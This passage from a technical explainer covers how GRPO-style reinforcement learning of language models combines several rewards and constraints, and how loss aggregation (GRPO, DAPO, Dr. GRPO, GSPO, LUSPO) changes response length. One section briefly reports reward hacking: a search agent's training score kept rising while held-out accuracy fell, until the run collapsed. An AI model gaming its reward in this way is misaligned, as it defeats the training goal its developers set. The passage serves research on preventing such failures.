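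The condition works partly by rewarding correctness twice, since only correct answers can earn brevity points. When the rewards are normalised separately, the condition raises the correlation between correctness and the advantage from 0.71 to 0.94, and lowers the correlation between the original brevity score and the advantage from 0.71 to 0.21.

Conditioning a penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 for a long answer, but only if it is correct. Response A, which is correct and long, then scores −1 on length, and the other three score 0. After separate normalisation, the advantages are −0.73 for A, 1.58 for B and −0.42 for both wrong answers, so A ranks last. The designer can avoid this by shifting the length scores so that the worst possible score is 0 before applying the condition.

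### What the condition changed in GDPO's experiment

Liu and colleagues applied this condition to the length reward and trained the same 7B model again, with both weights at 1:

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME over limit | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Average accuracy, five benchmarks | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 70.4% |
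| Average over limit | 0.9% | 10.7% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before this training. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Correctness fell slightly at the start of training and then recovered, whereas the unconditioned reward caused a large early drop.

Giving the length reward only to correct responses changes when a shorter response earns more. A short response that is correct with probability $p_{\text{short}}$ now earns $p_{\text{short}}(1+w)$ on average. Suppose long reasoning solves a hard problem 60% of the time and short reasoning solves it 20% of the time. With a length reward weight of $w = 1$, the unconditioned reward averages 1.2 for a short response and 0.6 for a long one. The conditioned reward averages 0.4 and 0.6, so the model earns more by reasoning at length. This fits the results,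 since the share of overlong responses rose most on AIME, the hardest benchmark.

Changing the weights also had more effect once the condition was in place. As the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25, GRPO's share of overlong AIME responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%. GDPO's share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell to 0.75, then barely changed, reaching 32.8% at 0.25.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into better accuracy holds at a weight of 1 but not at 0.25. At 0.25, GRPO averaged 70.6% across the benchmarks, about the same as GDPO's 70.4% at a weight of 1. GDPO still had the better trade-off, because 4.9% of its responses were over the limit, compared with 20.2% of GRPO's.

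### No signal until the first goal is met

A model can learn the second goal, brevity, only from groups with at least two correct responses. If three of four responses are wrong, the correct one gets the same advantage whether its brevity score is 2 or 8, because standardising removes the size of the gap between its reward and the others. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, only 1.4% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16 will contain two or more correct responses.

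This delay is acceptable when the second goal is brevity. Rewarding safety only when an answer is helpful would be dangerous, because training would then ignore the harm in unhelpful responses. The reward for the less important goal should therefore depend on meeting the more important one.

A gradual condition gives some signal earlier. Verma trained a search agent with a reward for the answer and four others for its behaviour, such as supporting the answer with retrieved text and avoiding unnecessary searches. The answer reward was F1, which measures the overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. Verma multiplied the combined behaviour score $b$ by a gate:

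$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,b,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when the answer is fully correct. An earlier run used a plain weighted sum. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training score kept rising to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

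Verma reports that the gate stopped this reward hacking. In a separate ablation, however, a run without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, so the gate may not be necessary to prevent collapse. A smooth gate is useful because it gives partial credit to partly correct answers. Verma argues that it also helps by keeping the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods do not differentiate the reward.

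A condition can also be wrong for some tasks. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents that work continuously, reports that gates for concise responses led an agent to explore too little on tasks requiring a chain of tool calls. The remedy was to reward correctness on every task, thoroughness on tasks with several steps, and brevity only where it did no harm.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

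With a constraint, the designer chooses one quantity to maximise and sets limits on the others. Let $J_R$ be the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost, such as the share of harmful responses, and $d$ the limit on that cost. The standard method combines them as

$$\mathcal{L}=J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as the weight on the cost. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and updating the multiplier:

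$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(J_C-d)\big).$$

For example, suppose the limit is 1% and $\alpha$ is 2. If 5% of responses are harmful, the multiplier rises by 0.08. If only 0.5% are harmful, it falls by 0.01, which gives the reward more relative weight in training.

According to Girgis and colleagues, two papers brought this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the individual parts of a combined reward model to keep the policy from over-optimising them. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues maximised a reward for helpfulness while limiting a separate score for harm. Designers can also combine constraints with ordinary weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the flexible goals fixed weights and the strict ones multipliers.

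For any fixed multiplier, $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted sum, so constraints have some of the same limits as weighted sums. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, over all possible policies, solving the Safe RLHF problem reduces to finding one number, $\lambda$. But these policies include random mixtures of styles. If the designer of the three-style model required an average brevity of 0.5, the solution would be to give full working half the time and bare answers the other half, with a multiplier of 0.75. In practice, the multiplier could drift above and below 0.75 while the model swung between the two styles.

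### Why one multiplier disturbs the others

Girgis and colleagues introduced Constrained GRPO in February 2026. They count each violation as 1 and each success as 0, so the designer can state a limit as a violation rate. Their method standardises the reward and each cost separately, then combines them using the multipliers.

Their Theorem 4.1 explains why they do not add the components first. Let $S$ be the reward minus the weighted costs, $\sigma_S$ its standard deviation in the group, and $D$ the combined gradient before division, so that the update is $g=D/\sigma_S$. Let $N_k$ be the gradient that would make violation $k$ more common. If the multipliers can change independently, then

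$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k}=-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S}+\frac{D}{\sigma_S^3}\,\text{Cov}(S,C_k).$$

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against violation $k$. The second rescales the entire update, including the parts for the reward and the other constraints, because changing the multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$. If the algorithm standardises each component separately, only the first term remains, and its denominator is the cost's own standard deviation.

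Suppose a reward and two costs are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, with every weight at 1. Doubling the first cost's multiplier changes the effective weights as follows:

| Component | Sum-then-normalise | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.22 → 0.12 | 1 → 1 |
| First cost | 0.87 → 0.96 | 1 → 2 |
| Second cost | 0.44 → 0.24 | 1 → 1 |

Under sum-then-normalise, doubling the multiplier increases the first cost's influence by only 10% and nearly halves the influence of everything else. The ratio between the reward and the second cost stays the same within this group, but it can change across a batch because each group has a different denominator.

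In the actual algorithm, the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1, so raising one always lowers the others. The full theorem includes this trade-off. Standardising the reward and each cost separately removes the additional effect of the shared denominator, but not the trade-off.

### Results in a grid world and in driving

In the grid world, Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1% each on the rates of stepping on lava and having a low battery. With separate standardisation, both rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers adjusted, and training varied less across the five seeds. With sum-then-normalise, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

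The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. They required the model to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and follow the correct direction in 99% of cases. Progress, comfort and similar measures formed the main reward. The benchmark's own score for a scene falls to zero if the model breaks any of the main safety rules, so it is a strictly conditioned reward.

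| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| tuned fixed weights, sum-then-normalise | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| tuned fixed weights, normalise-then-sum | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| constraints, sum-then-normalise | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| constraints, normalise-then-sum | 0.774 | 0.516 |
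| constraints with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constraints were better than fixed weights with either normalisation method, and in every paired comparison, normalising the rewards separately was better than summing them first. Training directly on the benchmark score made the model worse, which Girgis and colleagues attribute to the loss of signal whenever the model broke a rule. PPO with constraints did best on the synthetic scenes, but it needs a value model.

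The training curves show the failure that the theorem describes. Under sum-then-normalise, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model never reached the required 99% compliance and kept improving its progress along the route. With separate normalisation, compliance rose within about 1,000 steps. On the real test scenes, however, the model stayed on the drivable area only 92.8% of the time.

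*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted separate normalisation with a multiplier for training robots.

### Constraints on maths answers

For GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and set minimum rates for correct answers, correct format and valid integers. The required rate of correct answers was 75% for the 1.5B model, 90% for the 3B model and 95% for the 7B model.

| Model | Measure | GDPO | Constraints, sum-then-normalise | Constraints, normalise-then-sum |
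|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | correct | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| | tokens | 297 | 247 | 293 |
| 3B | correct | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| | tokens | 330 | 335 | 350 |
| 7B | correct | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| | tokens | 127 | 120 | 257 |

The smallest model gives the clearest evidence for constraints. Training it with constraints produced 8.3 points more correct answers than GDPO, at almost the same response length. The 7B model gained 11.9 points, but its responses were twice as long, so GDPO with a lower weight on length might have done as well. The paper does not report how much the results of this experiment varied between runs. All the models met their limits on the training problems but fell short on the test problems, so a constraint enforced in training does not guarantee the same rate on other problems.

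Choosing the limits is also difficult. If the model cannot satisfy one of them, its multiplier keeps rising and takes weight from everything else. Girgis and colleagues warn that this can stall training, so they set lower accuracy targets for smaller models.

### When the scorer is biased

A constraint also needs accurate scores, because the update to its multiplier compares the average score with a fixed limit. If a scorer adds 0.16 to every response's score, that comparison is off by 0.16. The same error does no harm in ordinary GRPO, where subtracting the group's mean score removes it.

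*Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains vision-language models with limits on both harm and refusals. It proves that if the limit on a rate is $d$ and the scorer overstates that rate by $b$, training steers towards a true rate of $d-b$. With a 10% limit on refusals and a scorer that overstates refusals by 16 percentage points, the target would be −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier for that limit would rise until it reached its maximum.

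In the paper's experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model overstated refusals by 0.16. The multiplier on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although a judge found that the trained model refused unnecessarily only 2% of the time. Averaged over three seeds, 7.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO, so the constraint gave little benefit.

### Why one reward falls while others rise

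Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, including a fixed weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers, Tchebycheff scalarisation and four methods that combine gradients. They also tested their own remedy, COVER. They call it interference when one reward falls well below its peak while another improves.

Three small models were trained for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. But 18 of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three rewards. Interference also occurred on other tasks. In one case, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

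Instability alone does not explain the decline. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% when trained on accuracy only, compared with 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards.

Their main theoretical result predicts how each average reward changes after a small update. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the step size, then

$$\Delta \bar r_m=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(r_m,s)\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

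Training raises a reward if responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that reward, and lowers it if they tend to score lower. Suppose a model answers in either a careful style or a terse one, and the terse style is less accurate but has a combined score 0.5 higher. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds of the terse style. The terse style's share of responses would grow from 50% to 99% in about 92 updates, with accuracy falling each time.

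COVER tracks this covariance, using each response's advantage in place of its combined score. If a running average $\bar c_m$ falls below a target $c_m^*$, it raises the weight on that reward:

$$\log\lambda_m^{\text{new}}=\log\lambda_m+\eta_\lambda\max(0,\,c_m^*-\bar c_m).$$

With a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy, COVER raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% and lowered its conciseness score from 0.959 to 0.859. A target of 0.15 gave no benefit. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step, ending at 74% of the total for the 0.40 target. At these higher targets, COVER therefore acted as a schedule that gave accuracy steadily more priority, and a larger fixed weight might have achieved much of the same gain.

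The covariance was also a poor warning in some of the worst cases. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content, although the covariance for content was rarely negative. COVER did not prevent this. Lu and Jiang note that their result applies to only one small update. They suggest that models differ partly in how much probability they already give to the best responses, but their proof relies on strong assumptions about the gradients.

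### What developers have used

Released models have often used simpler rules. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On unmarked prompts, raising the safety score further above 0.15 did not change the reward. The rule could also give a less safe response a higher reward. A response with a safety score of 0.14 would receive 0.14, while a response above the safety threshold with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would receive 0.05.

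DeepSeek-R1 added its accuracy, format and language-consistency rewards together without conditions. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) combined rewards for correct outcomes with length penalties and a language-consistency reward, and stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation.

The developers of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiply some rewards and add others:

$$R=m_{\text{lang}}\,g_{\text{fmt}}\,(0.5\,r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,\bar r_{\text{aux}}).$$

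The format check $g_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0 or 1, and the language score $m_{\text{lang}}$ lies between 0 and 1. A response with the wrong format receives no reward, even if its answer is correct. The check also rejects placeholders such as "none" in the reasoning section, because an earlier version of the model had left its reasoning empty. The auxiliary score $\bar r_{\text{aux}}$ covers length and signs of step-by-step reasoning. Correctness has no priority over this score, so if the score can reach 1, a wrong answer with an auxiliary score of 1 receives the same reward as a correct answer with an auxiliary score of 0.

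*LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. Success on one goal therefore cannot make up for failure on another, but rewards can become very rare. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and independently uses the right language 10% of the time, at most 4% of its responses get a reward of 1. At least 72% of groups of eight responses would then have only zero rewards, whereas a separate language reward would vary within 57% of groups.

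## How does the training loss itself change response length?

Responses can grow or shrink during training even when no reward depends on their length. The rewards determine each response's advantage, but the algorithm also has to average the losses of thousands of tokens into one number (loss aggregation). GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so two responses of different lengths can affect the model very differently even if they have the same advantage.

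### Why dividing by length is not neutral

Suppose the designer of the maths model drops the brevity reward, leaving only the reward for correctness. In the group of four responses, the correct answers then have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones an advantage of −1. If long answers have 1,000 tokens and short ones 100, GRPO gives each token the weight shown in the table below. The table omits the division by group size, which affects all four responses equally.

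| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B (correct, short) | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C (wrong, short) | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| D (wrong, long) | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces each token of the correct short answer ten times as strongly as each token of the correct long one. For wrong answers, the penalty per token is also ten times as strong for the short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it pushes a model towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

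The long answer's extra tokens do not make up for their smaller weights. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying every token's term by 0.001 multiplies the whole response's contribution to the gradient by 0.001. The ordinary policy gradient, which is the gradient of the average reward, has no such factor. GRPO therefore acts as if the four responses had advantages of 0.001, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.001, and so penalises the long wrong answer less than the short wrong one.

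Lu and Jiang's covariance formula, which predicts how an average reward changes after a small update, also works for length. Among responses with the same advantage $A$, the average length changes by about

$$\Delta \bar L\approx \eta A\left(1-\text{mean}(L)\cdot\text{mean}(1/L)\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of a response and $\eta$ the step size. The product of the two means is 1 if all lengths are equal and larger if they differ. Correct answers therefore get shorter and wrong ones get longer. If the model gives the four responses equally often and the step size is 20, one update shortens the correct answers from an average of 550 tokens to about 510 and lengthens the wrong ones to about 590. With the same divisor for every response, both averages would stay at 550.

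The average length of all four responses barely changes in this example, falling from 550 to 546. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, so the two pressures largely cancel when right and wrong answers have similar lengths. This holds even when most answers are wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each. A real update also changes the responses to other prompts, so the cancellation may not be exact.

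The balance shifts when right and wrong answers differ in length. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports this in a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and dividing each response's loss by its length strengthened the push towards reporting fewer objects. The remedy was to divide the loss by the same constant for every response.

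### Three divisors

GRPO and two of its main alternatives differ in what they divide by. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for a token's contribution to the objective, without the KL penalty, all three have the form

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}\right].$$

- GRPO uses the response's own length, $d_i=|o_i|$.
- DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, which is the same as dividing by the group's average length, $d_i=(|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|)/G$.
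- Dr. GRPO uses a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

For an advantage of 1 in the group above, and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the weights per token are:

| Rule | Divisor for the 100-token answer | Divisor for the 1,000-token answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | 550 | 550 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
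| Dr. GRPO | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both treat the tokens of short and long answers alike within a group. The smaller numbers for Dr. GRPO matter little, because optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor. The two rules differ between groups. If the advantages are equal, DAPO gives a token in a group whose answers average 500 tokens ten times the weight of a token in a group whose answers average 5,000, while Dr. GRPO gives both the same weight.

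### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives two reasons for averaging the loss over all tokens. GRPO puts a small weight on each token in a long response, which slows learning from good long solutions. It also means that GRPO only lightly penalises very long responses full of gibberish and repeated words. In the team's runs, averaging over all tokens slowed the growth in response length and in the randomness of the model's output.

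The token-level loss had a small effect on accuracy. The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding one technique at a time. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 41% to 42% when they added the token-level loss, after a penalty for overlong responses. They valued the change mainly for its stability. The one-point gain could be measurement noise. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same test four times, averaging 32 attempts each time as the DAPO team did, and the averages differed by up to 1.35 points.

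Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that DAPO's rule gives longer responses more influence in total. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the objective is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are their average token terms without the advantage. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as correct ones, they get twice the weight.

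Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but the ordinary policy gradient and Dr. GRPO have the same property, because a longer response contributes more terms to the sum. This property doesn't make the model prefer longer or shorter responses when their rewards are equal, though it may make training less stable if one side dominates the updates.

Their own method averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers on each side. They compared the three rules with everything else unchanged, using 16 responses per prompt and 500 steps. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks at the end of training:

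| Training problems | Model | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The mean per response gave higher final accuracy than the mean over all tokens in three of the four cases, but lower peak accuracy in three of the four. Balanced averaging had the highest final accuracy in three cases, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. These results don't show that removing GRPO's divisor makes a model more accurate.

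Developers choose between the rules partly by task. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to switch between brief and long reasoning, and averages over all tokens so that the long mode, which handles the hardest problems, does not learn more slowly. *λ-GRPO* (2025) instead adjusts a parameter during training that favours longer responses when positive and shorter ones when negative.

Advice on this point conflicts. Verma attributes length bias to taking the mean loss over all tokens and recommends the mean per response if answers grow while accuracy stays flat. This would restore the division by response length that Dr. GRPO removes, although Verma describes the aim as the same. Verma argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over many tokens, so each token is penalised less, but this is true of the mean per response and not of the mean over all tokens.

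### The experiments behind Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that the loss might be partly responsible for the growing length of R1-Zero's responses during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Many researchers read the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on and check its work.

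Other groups had reported similar growth with PPO, whose formula does not divide by response length. The team inspected five open-source PPO implementations: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided by response length, a practice older than GRPO. Growth in these PPO runs is therefore not evidence that responses lengthen without the bias.

The team suspects that the division by length came from pretraining code, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so the divisor is constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code divides by a number that changes from one response to another.

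To test the effect on training, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was similar.

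A second comparison used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on maths. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could easily look like the model was learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO removed most of the growth in length.

Both comparisons also removed the division by the group's standard deviation. This doesn't change the balance between rewards, but it does change how much each prompt counts. Without the division, the advantages in a group with one correct answer out of eight are spread about two thirds as widely as those in a group with four. If hard problems encourage longer responses, giving them less weight could by itself make a model's responses shorter.

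The divisor is still the more likely cause of the shorter wrong answers, because it acts directly on length and in the direction the team observed. A test could remove only the division by length, keep the standard deviation, and track the lengths of right and wrong answers to a fixed set of problems.

### Training on wrong answers

If responses grow longer because the loss penalises long wrong answers only lightly, a model that never trains on wrong answers should not show the same growth. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps on 8,000 puzzles, with five responses per puzzle and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

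Researchers compared GRPO with two simpler methods. The first raised the probability of the model's correct answers and ignored the wrong ones. The second also lowered the probability of wrong answers, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. All three methods discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

Under GRPO and the method that trained on both correct and wrong answers, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained only on correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed at similar, roughly constant lengths. The team concludes that wrong answers cause most of the growth in length.

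The experiment shows that training on wrong answers affects response length, but not why. None of the runs removed the division by length. The method that left out wrong answers also learned less, solving 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the method that used both right and wrong answers and 71.4% for GRPO, so some of the extra length may have been useful. As a model improves, the puzzles it still gets wrong are also increasingly hard, and these may need longer attempts under any loss.

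Samineni and colleagues attribute the bias described above to two features of GRPO acting together. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, and it divides that advantage by the response's length. Only the division by length creates the bias. The ordinary policy gradient also gives every token the same advantage when a response receives a single reward at its end, but it doesn't divide by length.

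Mu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the divisor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on correct answers only or wrong answers only, and repeated both runs with the loss from Dr. GRPO. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and how many points the model lost when they reduced the limit to 8,192:

| Training answers | Loss | Accuracy | Lost with the shorter limit |
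|---|---|---|---|
| wrong only | GRPO | 35.0% | 5.3 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 33.2% | 4.9 |
| correct only | GRPO | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 33.7% | 3.7 |

The larger losses in the last column suggest that training on wrong answers made the model depend more on long responses. Removing the length bias reduced that dependence only slightly, and the pattern was similar on AMC, an easier competition. Training on wrong answers may therefore lengthen responses for some reason other than the divisor. One possibility is that punishing a finished wrong answer also lowers the probability of the marker that ends it.

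### One ratio for the whole response: GSPO and LUSPO

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sums up as GRPO with sequence-level importance ratios. GRPO's probability ratios for single tokens can be very noisy. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, because an update can change which ones a token uses. GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the response:

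$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},\qquad \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right].$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. GSPO remains in use, for example in *ACLArena* (2026), which applies it at every stage of training language agents on the grounds that it is more stable over long tasks.

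The objective contains no visible division by length, but the exponent brings it back in the gradient. As *HISPO* (2026) also derives, a response that the clip does not affect contributes

$$s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

When $s_i$ is close to 1, each token has the same weight as under GRPO, 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token one.

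In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that GSPO's clipping makes the bias worse. GSPO clips whole responses, so a clipped response loses all its tokens from the update. With the paper's limits of 0.998 and 1.0025, a wrong answer drops out when its ratio has fallen by 0.2%, and a correct one when its ratio has risen by 0.25%, so wrong answers tend to drop out first. The pressure to shorten correct answers then outweighs the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. In the earlier four-response example, one update with the same step size would cut the average length from 550 to about 529 tokens if both wrong answers dropped out, compared with 546 if all four responses took part.

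Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{LUSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\cdot|o_i|\right].$$

The length cancels in the gradient, so apart from the ratio $s_i$, each token has a weight of 1 in both the 100-token and the 1,000-token answer.

The team trained two text models on the DAPO maths problems, with eight responses per prompt. The larger one is a mixture-of-experts model:

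| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| | MATH500 | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| | average tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3 30B | AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| | average tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |

LUSPO's responses were 51% longer for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one, and both models were more accurate. The reward partly depended on length, because it penalised responses close to the length limit. However, the penalty applied to both methods and only began at 28,672 tokens, far above the average lengths.

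The team compared LUSPO with GRPO only on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. In otherwise identical runs, responses grew under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO, while LUSPO kept them long. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.0% for GRPO, 43.6% for GSPO and 45.6% for LUSPO. The evidence that LUSPO is more accurate than GRPO is weak, because most of its lead came from one benchmark, LogicVista. On the other five, LUSPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 43.6%.

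### How much of the growth comes from the loss?

Liu, Chen and colleagues present the bias as one reason why responses grow under GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider it serious only in GSPO. They think it is minor in GRPO because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The four-response example shows how both teams can be partly right. Wrong answers can become much longer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found, while the pressures on average length largely cancel, as Liu, Yin and colleagues argue.

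The main alternative explanation for longer responses is that longer reasoning solves more problems and so earns more reward. The Dr. GRPO runs support this for early training, since responses grew along with the reward even without the divisor. The bias better explains the later growth, after the reward had levelled off.

It is less clear how far the bias explains R1-Zero's response length. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length, so the explanation only works if DeepSeek's code followed the earlier formula from *DeepSeekMath*. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This weakens the view that longer responses are a sign of better reasoning but doesn't refute it, because a model may reflect more on problems it finds hard.

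Changing the training problems can reverse the trend in response length even when the loss stays the same. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model with GSPO, its responses shrank on a broad set of science questions but grew once they added the DAPO maths problems, which need more reasoning. Both runs used the same divisor, so its effect was too weak to outweigh that of the harder problems.

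Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar effect with GRPO on geometry problems. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Training only on problems the model solved at most 25% of the time made responses much longer but barely improved accuracy. Training only on problems it solved at least 75% of the time made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

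Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's divisor, because hard problems produce more wrong answers. The number of wrong answers cannot be the whole reason, since each one also has an advantage of smaller magnitude when most of the group is wrong. Training may instead have lengthened responses because longer attempts succeeded slightly more often on hard problems. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that much of the extra length was wasted, which fits a bias from the divisor better.

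## Why do learned reward models favour long answers?

Length bias can come from the reward as well as from the training loss. Many learned reward models give longer answers higher scores, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more, even if the designer did not intend to reward length. Language models used as judges can have the same bias, and so can rubrics that add up many separate criteria.

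### How a preference becomes a length reward

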